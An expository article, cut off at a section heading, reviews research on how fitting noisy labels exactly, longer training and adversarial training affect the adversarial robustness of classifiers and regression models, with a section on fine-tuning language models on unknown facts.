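A model that fits its training labels exactly also fits the wrong ones. If the photograph classifier has memorised a mislabelled dog as a cat, an attacker can make it misclassify any other dog photograph that is close enough to alter into that one. This is true of any kind of model, however well it classifies dogs in general. Adversarial error is therefore at least the probability that a new photograph is close enough for the attacker to alter into a memorised, mislabelled photograph of the same true category.

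Belkin and colleagues proved this, assuming that every input has some chance of getting a wrong label. If small balls cover the whole input space, then with enough examples every ball almost certainly contains one with a wrong label, and a model that fits every example exactly gives the wrong answer there. Every point in the space is therefore close to an error, and more data brings the errors closer.

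### Low test error with mistakes nearby

Fitting wrong labels exactly may barely affect the test error, which researchers call benign overfitting. One method that Belkin and colleagues analysed shows how this can happen. It labels a new point by a weighted vote among its nearest training examples, and an example's weight grows without limit as the new point approaches it. The method therefore reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones, but a short distance from a wrongly labelled example, the neighbours outvote it.

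Suppose a classifier weights each neighbour's vote by one over its distance from the input, and a mislabelled example has nine correctly labelled neighbours about one unit away. The wrong label wins only within about 1/9 of a unit of the mislabelled example. In ten dimensions, a ball of that radius has about three ten-billionths of the volume of a ball of radius 1. But an attacker who can move inputs by half a unit can cause an error from anywhere within 0.61 units of the example, and a ball of that radius has 0.7% of the volume of the unit ball. The vulnerable region is therefore about 25 million times as large as the region where the classifier is wrong. Belkin and colleagues proved that, with suitable weights and enough neighbours, the test error of such a vote approaches the Bayes error as the amount of training data grows.

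How much of the input space a wrong label affects depends on the method. Suppose the training examples are the corners of triangles, or of their equivalents in d dimensions, and one corner of one such shape is mislabelled. A rule that copies the nearest example is wrong on roughly 1/d of that shape, while a rule that interpolates between the corners is wrong on about 1/2^d of it. In ten dimensions, these fractions are about 10% and 0.1%.

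Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, found the same split between error on new inputs and error under attack in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. With more weights than examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest overall size. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, this model's error on new inputs goes to zero as the data grow, but its error under attack grows without limit unless the noise is very small.

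A simple example shows why. Suppose each input has 100,000 independent coordinates with a variance of 0.0001, so its length is about 3.2. The correct answer is always zero, but the labels of the 1,000 training examples contain random noise with a variance of 1. The exact fit with the smallest weights spreads this noise over all the coordinates, and its weight vector has a length of about 10. A new input is nearly at right angles to this vector, so the prediction is typically off by only 0.1. However, an attacker can move the input in the direction of the weight vector. A move of 0.1, about 3% of the input's length, shifts the prediction by 1, which is the typical size of the label noise.

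Hao and Zhang attribute the problem to the noise, because an exact fit to noiseless data stays robust in their setting. They also study ridge regression, which penalises large weights. If the correct answer depends on many weak coordinates, no penalty strength makes both errors small.

### How many noisy examples guarantee brittleness

Sanyal and colleagues calculated how many training examples are enough to make any model that fits every label vulnerable to attack. In the simplest version of their theorem, the data fall into N equally likely clusters. All the points in a cluster belong to the same category, and an attacker can move any point to any other in its cluster. Each training label is wrong with probability η. With (N/η)·ln(N/δ) examples, the probability that every cluster contains a mislabelled example is at least 1 − δ. When every cluster does, any model that fits all the labels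 has an adversarial error of 100%.

For 100 clusters, 1% noise and δ = 5%, this comes to about 76,000 examples. Each cluster contains 7.6 wrong labels on average. The chance that a given cluster has no wrong labels is about 0.05%, so the chance that at least one of the 100 clusters has none is at most 5%.

In the more general theorem of Paleka and Sanyal, N is the number of balls needed to cover all possible inputs, and each ball has half the attack radius, so that an attacker can again move between any two of its points. The balls may have very different probabilities and may contain both categories. If the number of examples is at least

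(8N/η)·ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, any exact fit has an adversarial error of at least 1/4. With the same numbers as before, this takes about 660,000 examples, nearly nine times as many as for clusters. The guarantee is weaker because some balls may be too improbable to catch a wrong label. The more common category holds at least half of the probability, and the balls that are dense enough in that category hold at least half of that.

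The theorem also applies to part of the data. If a single ball holds 20% of the inputs, about 15,000 examples with 1% label noise are enough to guarantee an adversarial error of at least 5%. A data set with many near-duplicates could therefore become vulnerable with far fewer examples than the general formula requires.

Paleka and Sanyal found that random label errors are almost as harmful as errors made by a saboteur who chooses which inputs to mislabel. At the same error rate, random errors cause at least half as much adversarial error, provided that the attack radius is twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

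### Why real networks are more brittle than the theorem requires

Paleka and Sanyal estimate that their theorem would need more than 10^784 examples for handwritten digits and changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. Counting the balls exactly gives about 10^548, still far more than anyone could collect. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, yet label noise clearly harms networks trained on it.

The explanation still doesn't fit the experiments if we count only the balls needed to cover real images, which fill a small part of the space of possible images. If photographs vary in only k directions, the number of balls is proportional to 1/ρ^k, where ρ is the attack radius. An attack a quarter as large would then need 4^k times as much noise to do the same damage. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, reaching an adversarial error of 80% took about 10% noise with changes of 0.004 per pixel, or about one step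 of brightness out of 255. With changes of 0.001, it took about 70%. That is seven times the noise for an attack a quarter as large, which gives a k of about 1.4, and photographs surely vary in more directions than that.

A better proof can't close the gap for every model and every kind of data either. Paleka and Sanyal consider points spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, whose category depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. They show that some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples exactly and still have an adversarial error close to zero against attacks that move a point by less than 1/4. In 3,072 dimensions, that is about 19 trillion examples. Random points on such a sphere are so far apart that an attacker starting from a new point almost never has a mislabelled example within reach.

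A robust exact fit can exist, so part of the harm must come from which exact fit training finds. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a horizontal line in a plane. One model fits each wrong label with a tiny interval on the line, and few other points are close enough to be vulnerable. Another uses a T-shaped region, whose narrow stem touches the line at the mislabelled point and whose wide bar runs just above the line. Both models have low test error because real inputs stay on the line. But an attacker can push any point under the bar up into it, so about 1/η examples are enough to make a large share of inputs vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that neural networks behave more like the second model, since they tend to vary smoothly in directions where the data do not vary. They conjecture, but have not proved, that for networks with one hidden layer the number of examples needed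 grows only polynomially with the dimension and the width.

The way a model represents its inputs can also determine whether it fits wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues give an example in which the inputs lie in short intervals around whole numbers, and the label depends on the binary digits of the nearest whole number. A model that uses those digits must give every point in an interval the same label, so it can't fit scattered wrong labels. Its best fit therefore has errors on the training set, but no test error and no adversarial error. A model that can use arbitrary intervals can fit all the wrong labels and still have no test error, but its adversarial error is then at least 10%.

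### Experiments with added noise

Sanyal and colleagues tested this in a network, using one image of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST. They made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to the pixels, then flipped a share of the labels. When the pixel noise was weak, images of the same digit were nearly identical, so the network couldn't single out the mislabelled ones and left them unfitted. Both its test error and its adversarial error stayed low. When the pixel noise was strong, the network could tell individual images apart by their noise, and it fitted every label. Over a range of noise rates, its test error then stayed close to zero, but its adversarial error, measured with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, rose considerably.

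The network became more vulnerable to attack late in training. At iteration 20, it had learned the correctly labelled images but not the mislabelled ones, and far fewer attacks succeeded than at iteration 160, when it had fitted both. Most successful attacks produced images that were close to memorised mislabelled images in the network's internal representation. For example, altered 0s that the network classified as 1s lay near training images of 0s labelled 1, as the theory predicts.

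Sanyal and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the full MNIST dataset after giving random labels to varying shares of the training digits. As the share of random labels grew, the network's adversarial error rose steeply, while its test error rose much more slowly.

Adversarial training leaves a small share of wrong labels unfitted. After Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set, an ordinary network still reached 100% training accuracy. An adversarially trained one got 997 training examples wrong, and 994 of those had random labels. Of the 9,000 random labels in the 60,000-digit training set, about 8,100 would have been wrong, so the adversarially trained network still memorised about 7,100 wrong labels.

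Sanyal and colleagues also identified genuine labelling mistakes in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and report that robustly trained networks fitted none of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had found those mistakes among the images that such networks got wrong.

Fitting the labels exactly can hurt a model even when every label is correct. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) describes experiments with linear classifiers trained to resist attacks. The classifiers had lower robust error when enough labels were flipped to make an exact robust fit impossible than when they fit the clean labels exactly. This suggests that wrong labels do most of their damage when the model can fit them, though the paper does not recommend adding wrong labels.

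Correcting all the labels would not be enough to make a network robust. Sanyal and colleagues argue that ordinary training also favours decision boundaries that are too simple. They trained a network on the 100 detailed categories of CIFAR-100, then grouped its answers into broader categories. This network was harder to fool than one trained on the broad categories alone.

### Human mistakes and unusual examples

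Paleka and Sanyal found that human annotators' mistakes, which are not random, do less harm than random ones. They used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each image's label was decided by a majority vote of three people. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and about 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. They trained networks to fit these labels exactly, and did the same with the original labels and with labels that had random mistakes at the same rate. On both datasets, random mistakes led to higher adversarial error than human ones. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

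They attribute this to people mislabelling unusual images, which have few neighbours. They measured how unusual an image is by how much worse a network does on it when the image is missing from the training set. The images that people had mislabelled scored higher than average on this measure. In a related theoretical example, half of the inputs fall into A common groups and half into B rare ones, where B is much larger than A. If random noise affects all groups, a training set of only about A examples is enough to make every exact fit vulnerable. If the same amount of noise affects only the rare groups, some exact fit has an adversarial error of only about A/B.

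Refusing to fit noise can also cause errors on unusual images. Sanyal and colleagues draw on Vitaly Feldman's 2020 argument that a rare kind of cat may appear only once in a training set. A learning algorithm can't tell that cat from a mislabelled example, since nothing else in the data supports its label. But other cats of the same kind will appear in new photographs, and a network that has memorised the one example can recognise them. Suppose a network leaves 1,500 of its 50,000 training photographs unfitted, 500 because their labels are wrong and 1,000 because the animals are rare. If those rare kinds are equally common in new photographs, they make up 2% of them, and the network may get many of those wrong.

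Sanyal and colleagues found such cases in CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They identified pairs of nearly identical images, one from the training set and one from the test set, both of which an adversarially trained network got wrong and an ordinary network got right. The training images that adversarially trained networks failed to fit were also more unusual than average, by a measure similar to Paleka and Sanyal's.

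Accuracy falls further when a network is trained against stronger attacks. A network trained in the ordinary way had 99.98% accuracy on its training images and 95.25% on test images. Training it against image changes of up to 0.25 in straight-line distance lowered these figures to 97.23% and 92.77%, and raising the limit to 1.0 lowered them to 86.03% and 81.62%. Rare examples that the network failed to fit explain only part of this loss, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

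### How closely a model can follow the noise

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied how closely a model can fit noise in its labels before its robustness suffers. Each of their n training labels is the true value plus a random error ξ, and they considered every method whose predictions come within δ of all the labels. An attacker who can move a new input by up to r can move it onto whichever training example within that distance has the largest label error. The prediction there differs from the true value by about |ξ| − δ or more.

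In d dimensions, an attacker can reach about nr^d training examples, ignoring constant factors. If δ is small compared with the noise and this number is far below 1, the fit adds about nr^d to the squared error under attack. Once the attacker can usually reach at least one example, the added error no longer shrinks as the data grow. When many examples are within reach, the added error grows with the logarithm of their number. More data can make a near-exact fit less robust because it puts more large errors within the attacker's reach.

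The damage becomes negligible if δ is larger than a constant times √ln n. Peng and Yang call this a low degree of interpolation, but a δ that large hardly requires the model to fit the noise, because the largest of n normally distributed errors is only about √(2 ln n) standard deviations. If δ grows more slowly than √ln n, robustness still suffers, unless the attack is too small to reach a training example.

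In simulations with a single input variable, a method that fits the data exactly was much more vulnerable to attack than an ordinary smoothing method. With 80 examples and no attack, the squared error was 0.072 for the smoothing method and 0.093 for the exact-fitting method. When an attacker could move the input by 0.05, on a range from −2 to 2, the errors rose to 0.158 and 0.827. In a second task with attacks of 0.1, increasing the data from 80 to 300 examples lowered the smoothing method's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the exact-fitting method's error from 1.233 to 2.246.

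Peng and Yang also trained a neural network of fixed size to predict the fuel consumption of cars from 300 examples. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, the median error on new cars rose by 14% between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, from 0.595 to 0.681. When an attack could change the inputs, which were scaled from 0 to 1, by up to 0.1, the median error more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The error without attacks was lowest after 30 passes, and the error under attack was lowest after 20. The increase under attack was smaller with seven input dimensions instead of two.

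The number of examples within reach can explain this difference. An attacker can expect to reach about one example when r is n^(−1/d). For 300 cars, this threshold is about 0.06 with two inputs and 0.44 with seven, so an attack of 0.1 is above the threshold with two inputs but below it with seven. For 50,000 photographs with 3,072 independent dimensions, the threshold would be 0.996, nearly the full range of a pixel value. As with the covering theorem, we can conclude little about photographs from this result unless their effective dimension is low.

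### What a larger model changes

A model just large enough to fit every training label can have higher test error than a smaller or a much larger one. As model size increases, test error falls, then rises to a peak near the size at which the model can first fit the training data exactly, then falls again. This pattern is called double descent, and Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues described it in modern neural networks in 2020.

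The linear example from earlier, again with 1,000 training examples whose labels are pure noise with variance 1, shows how the peak arises. The table varies the number of coordinates p, which is also the number of weights, and keeps the typical input length at 3.2. By standard formulas, the noise adds p/(999 − p) to the average squared error when p is below 999, and 1,000/(p − 1,001) when p is above 1,001. The last column gives the average squared shift in the prediction that an attacker can cause by moving an input a distance of 0.1.

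| Weights | Exact fit | Added test error | Squared shift under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | No | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 990 | No | 110 | 109 |
| 1,010 | Yes | 111 | 112 |
| 2,000 | Yes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | Yes | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | Yes | 0.01 | 1.0 |

A model with 1,010 weights has very little freedom in how it fits 1,000 labels, and the only weights that fit them are enormous. With 100,000 weights, many sets fit, and the smallest barely worsens predictions on new inputs. But the effect of an attack levels off at 1, however large the model becomes. This agrees with the law of robustness, because each additional weight here also adds an input dimension. A neural network can gain parameters without gaining input dimensions, so increasing its size may protect it more against attacks.

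Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, tested whether image networks overfit as harmlessly as the theory of very large models suggests. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, a network could train to an exact fit without getting worse on held-out images. On ImageNet, they trained a network for 500 passes instead of the usual 90, and its performance on held-out images peaked partway through. They attribute the difference to ImageNet's label noise combined with its size. ImageNet has about a million images, so the networks, with about ten million parameters, have about ten per image, compared with about 200 per image for networks of that size on CIFAR-10.

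Wen and colleagues studied a linear classifier trained on two noisy clusters of points, with some of the labels wrong. They proved that if the number of parameters grows only in proportion to the number of examples, a classifier that fits every label has a test error that does not shrink to zero with more data. Stopping training early avoids this. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with between 10% and 60% of the labels flipped. Even with 200 parameters per image, the network's accuracy on held-out images rose at first and then fell sharply as it fitted the wrong labels.

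Wen and colleagues trained networks of up to four times the standard width on data with 20% of the labels flipped. Wider networks were more accurate at the end of training, but their best accuracy during training hardly depended on width. Extra width therefore reduced the accuracy lost by fitting the noise, but didn't help networks that stopped training before fitting it. The researchers did not measure adversarial error, so the experiment doesn't show whether extra width also limits the damage to robustness.

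*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that nearly all results on benign overfitting in neural networks require far more input dimensions than examples. CIFAR-10 has far fewer input dimensions than examples, so theory offers little reassurance that fitting wrong labels is harmless for images.

Adversarial training creates label noise of its own, because an altered image keeps the original's label even if the change has made that label less certain. According to *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), this mismatch explains much of the overfitting in adversarial training and may partly explain why robust models have to be so large.

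### Facts that a language model does not know

Something similar can happen when developers fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. A new fact may be correct, but if nothing the model has already learned supports it, the model has to memorise it individually, as it would a wrong label.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it give false answers to questions it used to get right. They sorted simple questions, such as which city is the capital of a country, by whether a model with 1.5 billion parameters always or never answered them correctly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, and tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Its accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93% during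 the first one or two passes, while it was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it memorised the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%. The drop reproduces a result Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024.

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly damaged its knowledge of people from its original training, and it learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing old facts into the new data only partly prevented the damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that false answers become more common as the share of new facts in the fine-tuning data increases.

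A lack of capacity does not seem to be why accuracy on known facts drops. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Accuracy on known facts dropped by 39 points when the model learned a million facts about places with realistic names. For places with random codes, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every scale, although the model learned all the new facts in both cases. Storing one of about 200 countries for each of a million places takes fewer than 8 million bits, probably less than 1% of what such a model can store. The experiment therefore shows that false answers can appear long before memory runs out, but it doesn't test what happens when memory is nearly full.

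The size of the drop depended on how similar the new names were to real ones in the model's internal representation. With 10,000 new facts, the drop was 2.1 points for random codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two kinds of partly realistic names, and 10.3 for fully realistic ones. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how much the two names' representations overlap. A memorised exception therefore causes errors on similar inputs, as a mislabelled dog does, but here the errors appear on ordinary questions without an attacker.

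The harm is also easier to prevent than the harm in the theorems about wrong labels, where every exact fit is vulnerable once there are enough noisy examples. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy. This limited the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many of the new facts. A penalty on changes to the parameters themselves worked much less well. If the new facts are not needed, developers can train only the model's attention layers, which pass information between words. With this restriction, the model learned only 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the known ones. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions and answers, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with the penalty on output probabilities.

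## What longer training does when the labels are right

Longer training can make a model brittle even if every label is correct. Gilmer and colleagues showed this on the two spheres. They set up a quadratic network that made no errors and trained it further. After 1,000 steps, a search could find adversarial examples.

### Training a perfect network further

The network had 1,000 hidden units and was trained on a fixed set of one million points in 500 dimensions. At the start, it assigned points on the inner sphere a 0.0016 probability of being on the outer sphere, and points on the outer sphere a 0.9994 probability. If all its αᵢ were equal, these probabilities would imply that each was about 0.76, and the boundary would be a sphere of radius 1.15, halfway between the classes. As training went on, the average loss on test points fell, but the loss on the worst points that a search could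 find rose rapidly. The number of αᵢ outside the correct range grew at a similar rate.

The loss for each point is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. The loss stays above zero however accurate the network is, and at the start it averaged about 0.0011. Doubling the network's output would leave the boundary unchanged but lower the average loss to about 0.0000015. Gradient descent therefore keeps adjusting the network even when it makes no errors.

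Some of these adjustments move the boundary and can create errors while barely raising the average loss. Suppose αᵢ rises from 0.76 to 1.1 along one axis and stays the same along the others. The network then misclassifies an inner point only if at least about 71% of the point's squared length lies along that axis. For a random point in 500 dimensions, the probability of this is below 10⁻¹³⁰, so no training set will contain such a point. But for an inner point that lies entirely along that axis, the network gives the wrong answer with 93% confidence. If training then doubles all the outputs to lower the average loss, this confidence rises to more than 99%. The average loss falls because the network becomes more confident on typical inputs, even though the errors remain.

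The perfect network got worse because training kept lowering its loss on a fixed sample. The number of training steps alone was not the problem, since the same design became perfect when it trained on fresh points at every step, and the ReLU network trained this way at least did not get worse. The ReLU network's loss on new points fell below 10⁻⁹, while the average distance to the nearest error levelled off. The perfect network's training error was almost certainly zero throughout, so reaching zero training error can't explain the change.

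### Better accuracy with less robustness

Networks for photographs can also become more accurate and more vulnerable at the same time. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 256 × 256 pixels by copying pixels, and tracked convolutional networks throughout training. The test error kept falling. The loss on test images, however, reached its lowest point after 40 to 50 passes through the data and then rose, and the adversarial error rose with it. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 0.08% of its range, about a fifth of one brightness step. (The paper's introduction says that the damage begins after the lowest training loss, but its measurements show that the turning point is the lowest test loss.)

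Test loss can rise while test error falls because each mistake adds more to the loss as a network grows more confident. Suppose a two-category classifier gets 10% of its test images wrong, and its output is always 5 or −5. Each mistake adds about 5 to the total loss, so the average loss is about 0.5. If the outputs double, the average loss doubles too, although every answer stays the same. Doubling the outputs doesn't move the decision boundary, so greater confidence alone would not make the network easier to fool. The rise in adversarial error therefore shows that the networks' boundaries had moved closer to the test images.

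A small attack on an image raises the loss by roughly the size of the attack times the slope of the loss at that image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that after about 50 passes through the training data, the average slope kept falling on training images but rose on test images. Someone who measured the slope only on training images would have concluded that robustness was improving.

CIFAR-10 contains some wrong labels, which could have contributed to that result. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* describes an experiment that makes this explanation less likely. Small networks were trained to tell handwritten 1s from 3s on a cleaned version of MNIST with very little label noise. They still resisted attacks better when training stopped early than when it ran to the end.

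The paper also proves that exact fitting can reduce robustness in linear regression even when the labels are correct. The inputs have d independent normal coordinates with variance 1, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of them, with a weight vector of length 1. An attacker can move an input only in directions that leave the correct answer unchanged. With four times as many coordinates as examples, the exact fit with the smallest weights has a component of only 0.25 along the correct weight vector. It also has a component of length 0.43 in directions that don't affect the correct answer, which an attacker can exploit. The table puts these values into the paper's formula for the squared error.

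| Prediction rule | Error without attack | Error under an attack of size 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Same weights, halved | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Always zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Of the three rules, the exact fit performs best without an attack and worst under attack. Halving the weights shrinks the irrelevant component, though the model then no longer fits its training data. The paper instead penalizes large weights, which has a similar effect.

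Hao and Zhang found that exact fits to noiseless data stay robust, but they studied data for which the exact fit's ordinary error goes to zero as the number of examples grows. In the example above, the ordinary error is 0.75 even without noise, because the model has too few examples to find the true direction. So when data are scarce, an exact fit may not be robust even if the labels are correct.

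### Overfitting in adversarial training

Adversarial training, which uses images altered as an attacker would alter them, can also go on too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* when they repeated the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The procedure cuts the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, after 100 and 150 passes through the training data. Shortly after the first cut, the adversarial error on test images reached a low of 43.2%. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, although the loss on attacked training images had kept falling.

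They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table shows adversarial error for changes of up to 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Data | Lowest during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The effect had distorted comparisons between training methods. TRADES, a newer method that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness, had a reported adversarial error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues showed that this figure also depended on stopping early. When they ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. The older method could match the 43.4% if it was also stopped at the right time.

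Smoother learning-rate schedules produced the same decline more gradually, so the cut in the learning rate is not the underlying cause. Widening the network did not prevent the decline either. It generally lowered both the best and the final adversarial error, but a considerable gap between them remained at every width. Additional data helped more, which fits the result on the spheres. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by another classifier, they no longer saw severe overfitting, and the lowest error for a smaller network fell from about 46.7% to 40.2%.

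The label noise that adversarial training creates might still contribute to robust overfitting. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* tests this with linear classifiers on artificial data whose labels depend on a single coordinate. Ordinary adversarial training, with changes of up to 0.1 per coordinate, pushed about 8% of the training inputs across the true boundary, making their labels wrong. A second version allowed only changes that could not cross the boundary. The two versions had similar robust errors, and in both, training to the limit gave worse results than stopping earlier. Robust overfitting can therefore occur without label noise, though noise may still make it worse in image networks.

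In these experiments, much of the damage came after the classifier had already reached 100% accuracy on attacked training inputs. Further training increased the margin, the distance from the boundary to the closest training example. In high dimensions, training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, so increasing the margin means giving weight to many coordinates unrelated to the label. This makes the classifier more vulnerable to an attacker who can change every coordinate. For example, changing every coordinate by 0.1 can shift the output by 0.1 when a weight vector of length 1 is concentrated on a single coordinate, but by 8.9 when it is spread evenly over 8,000.

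Adversarial training can even leave a model less robust than ordinary training does. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved this for linear classifiers trained on correctly labelled data with fewer examples than input dimensions. One coordinate determines the category, and the rest are random. In one experiment the informative coordinate is always +6 or −6, and training against changes of 4.5 to it reduces its useful size to 1.5. The classifier then gives it only a quarter as much weight relative to the random coordinates, and makes so many more mistakes on unaltered inputs that its robust error rises. They saw the same pattern when small black masks covered parts of CIFAR-10 images and there were few training images, but adversarial training helped when there was enough data.

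### Exact fits that resist attack

None of these experiments shows that an exact fit must be brittle. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied data that both a robust network and a fragile one can fit exactly, and proved that gradient training leads to a fragile one. The inputs fall into k clusters in d dimensions, each belonging to one of two categories. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another.

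A robust network for this task needs only one ReLU per cluster, which responds only to inputs near that cluster's centre. A simpler rule adds up the centres of one category, subtracts those of the other, and checks whether an input points in the resulting direction. With 100 tight clusters in 10,000 dimensions, each centre is 100 units from the origin. The robust network gives the same answer for any input within about 50 units of a centre. An attacker can change the simpler rule's answer by moving an input about 10 units from a centre, because small steps along all 100 centres can be combined.

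Gradient training produces networks with the same weakness as the simpler rule. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and training in infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough for every example to be classified correctly, further training turns the weights towards a solution, possibly only a local one, to the problem of classifying every example with a fixed margin using the smallest possible weights. Frei and colleagues proved that all such networks classify new inputs well, but that moving an input by a distance of order √(d/k) changes almost every answer when both categories have a fair share of the clusters. The same move works on every input of a category, and on every network that this training could produce. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had already described a case in which a robust network exists but gradient training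 does not find it.

The theorem holds for networks of any width, so extra capacity doesn't help here. Under Bubeck and Sellke's law, a smooth fit to noisy data needs many parameters, but training may not find that fit even when the network has enough of them.

The nearest-neighbour rule, a much older method, is robust on the same data. It gives each new input the label of the closest training example, so its training error is zero by design (unless identical inputs have different labels). Frei and colleagues note that when the clusters are tight, an attacker must move an input a distance of order √d to change the rule's answer. So two methods can both have zero training error but differ greatly in robustness.

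For regression, Peng and Yang's results imply that an exact fit need not add error when the labels are correct, because the extra error they derive for exact fits comes entirely from errors in the labels. They conclude that when the labels are noisy, no improvement in network design can make an exact fit optimally robust unless the attack is very small. The design can matter a great deal, however, when the labels are correct.

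*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) gives an example of such a design. It uses the same kind of clustered data but changes the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output. The new function multiplies a ReLU's output by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's weights, so a unit responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

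Suppose one category has six clusters, with centres of length 1 at right angles to one another. If a unit points towards their average, the cosine of its angle with each centre is 0.41. With ordinary ReLUs, its responses to the six centres add up to 2.4, while a unit that points at one centre has a total response of 1. Training favours the larger total, so the units learn the average. If the output depends on the cube of the cosine, as in one of Min and Vidal's versions, the total is 0.41 for the average direction and 1 for a single centre, so the units learn individual clusters. With ten clusters in all, the network that learns averages fails when inputs are moved by about 0.32, while the network that learns individual clusters withstands moves of up to about 0.71.

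Min and Vidal proved how robust the two solutions are, but it is partly a conjecture that training finds them. Simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions support the conjecture. The new activation function also made small networks more robust at telling even digits from odd ones in MNIST, with slightly better accuracy on unaltered images. However, the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain this improvement.

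When gradient descent leads to a fragile exact fit, even if robust ones exist, stopping it earlier would not necessarily avoid the fragility. In Min and Vidal's account, which assumes very small initial weights, the units' directions settle in an early phase, before the network begins to fit the data. An ordinary ReLU network would then already have its fragile directions while its training error was still high. In that case, changing the activation function would be more useful than accepting more training errors.

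### Features that predict well but are easy to alter

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) gave a more general reason why a classifier can be vulnerable while its training error is still well above zero. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argued that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can reverse with changes people hardly notice. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses these patterns because they improve its accuracy.

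To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a different category, then labelled it with that category. For example, an altered picture of a dog that the network classified as a cat was labelled "cat", though people still saw a dog. They then trained a new network on only these images. It classified unaltered test images far better than chance, so the small alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats.

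Preetum Nakkiran replied in the same year that some adversarial examples are just flaws in a particular network. He altered images in ways that fooled one network but not others, and a new network trained on the altered images learned nothing useful about real ones. The two experiments are compatible because each shows only that a certain kind of adversarial example exists.

Frei and colleagues' clusters contain a fragile feature of the kind Ilyas and colleagues describe. An attacker moves the input along the sum of cluster centres, the same direction that separates the categories almost perfectly. This direction predicts the label well because it combines a little evidence from every cluster, which is also why an attacker can reverse the prediction with a small change to the input.

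Some sensitivity is present even before training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for many standard designs with random initial weights, the effect of a small change to every pixel grows with the square root of the number of input values. Each input value has less influence in a larger image, but an attacker can make the effects add up. By this rule, enlarging a photograph from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels makes the network about eight times as sensitive. This dependence on image size remained after ordinary training, but strong adversarial training largely removed it.

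Fragile features and early sensitivity can make a model brittle before it fits its data exactly, but longer training may still do further harm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks were vulnerable from the start and became more vulnerable late in training. Stopping at the lowest test loss may avoid that increase, but the model can still depend on patterns that an attacker can easily change.

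## How to choose an error target

There is no agreed procedure for choosing an error target, but research on the separate decisions suggests an order for making them. A developer first needs to know how low the error can go and how much harm each mistake does, then what error rate a test can confirm, and finally when to stop training.

Suppose a developer trains a network of fixed size to sort holiday pictures into ten categories, using 50,000 labelled photographs, of which 3%, or 1,500, have the wrong label. Later the developer trains the same design to block prohibited pictures, using 50,000 images with the same share of wrong labels. Some people will try to get past this filter.

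### Finding the floor

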